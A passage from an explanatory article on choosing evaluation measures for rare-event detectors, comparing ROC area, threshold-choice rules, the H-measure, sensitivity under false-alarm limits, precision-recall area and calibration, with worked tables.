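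Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, reply that Hand's result depends on how users set the threshold. If they instead flag a share of cases equal to the share of the costs due to misses, ρ/(1 + ρ), the ROC area does correspond to an average cost, with the same weights for every detector. They illustrate the importance of the threshold rule with two models, averaging over all cost shares equally:

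| How users set the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| From the costs, trusting the probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By the share of cases to flag | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Naive Bayes has the larger area under the ROC curve, 0.79 against 0.67, but its probabilities are poor. It is the better choice only if users ignore those probabilities and rely on its ranking.

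The reply shows that the ROC area can be a coherent measure of cost, but not that it suits rare events. At ρ = 100, the rule would flag 99% of the network traffic and cost about 50 times as much as B. Equal weight on all cost shares is not neutral either, because it puts half the weight on cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss and only 9% on cost ratios between 10 and 1,000. Hand's original default, a bell-shaped weighting centred on equal costs, puts about 2% on that range. The H-measure lets a team choose other weights, and a team assessing a rare-event detector should do so.

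### Limits on false alarms

A team with a fixed number of analysts may care less about a cost ratio than about how many alarms they can handle. It can then compare sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate, meaning the highest sensitivity any threshold gives without exceeding that rate. The reverse is also common. *CoT-Kinetics* (2025), for instance, which scores the reasoning of language models, reports the false-alarm rate at 95% sensitivity. With normally distributed scores, B's detector would give these results, and the last column shows the cost ratio at which each threshold would be the cheapest:

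| Requirement | Attacks caught | False alarms | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% of ordinary events flagged | 70 | 100 | About 10 |
| At most 1% of ordinary events flagged | 90 | 999 | About 150 |
| At least 95% sensitivity | 95 | About 2,480 | About 560 |

Choosing a limit because it is a round number therefore sets a cost ratio that nobody has discussed. Van Calster and colleagues object similarly to requiring at least 90% sensitivity in medicine, since the threshold needed to reach it can vary greatly with specificity and prevalence. A limit is easier to defend when it reflects a real constraint, such as analysts who can check only 100 false alarms per 100,000 events.

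*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead measures sensitivity under a limit on the share of alarms that are false. If at least half of the alarms had to be real, B's detector would catch about 65 attacks. This limit suits a team worried that analysts will stop trusting the detector, but the resulting sensitivity changes with prevalence, unlike sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate.

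### Matching the measure to the decision

For a general comparison of methods on several datasets, the ROC area is the safer single figure because it doesn't change with prevalence. The comparison should also include the ROC curves, so that readers with a particular use in mind can see where the curves cross. A laboratory that can test only its 50 most promising molecules should compare how many good molecules each method puts in its top 50. If the number of tests is not yet known, the precision-recall area is a reasonable substitute. A security team with a fixed staff should compare sensitivity at the false-alarm rate its staff can handle. A team that can give even a rough range for ρ should use a cost curve or a decision curve.

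A team that plans to set its threshold at t* also has to check calibration, which neither area measures because both depend only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but would lead a surgeon who followed the model to advise even the women at highest risk against the more extensive operation.
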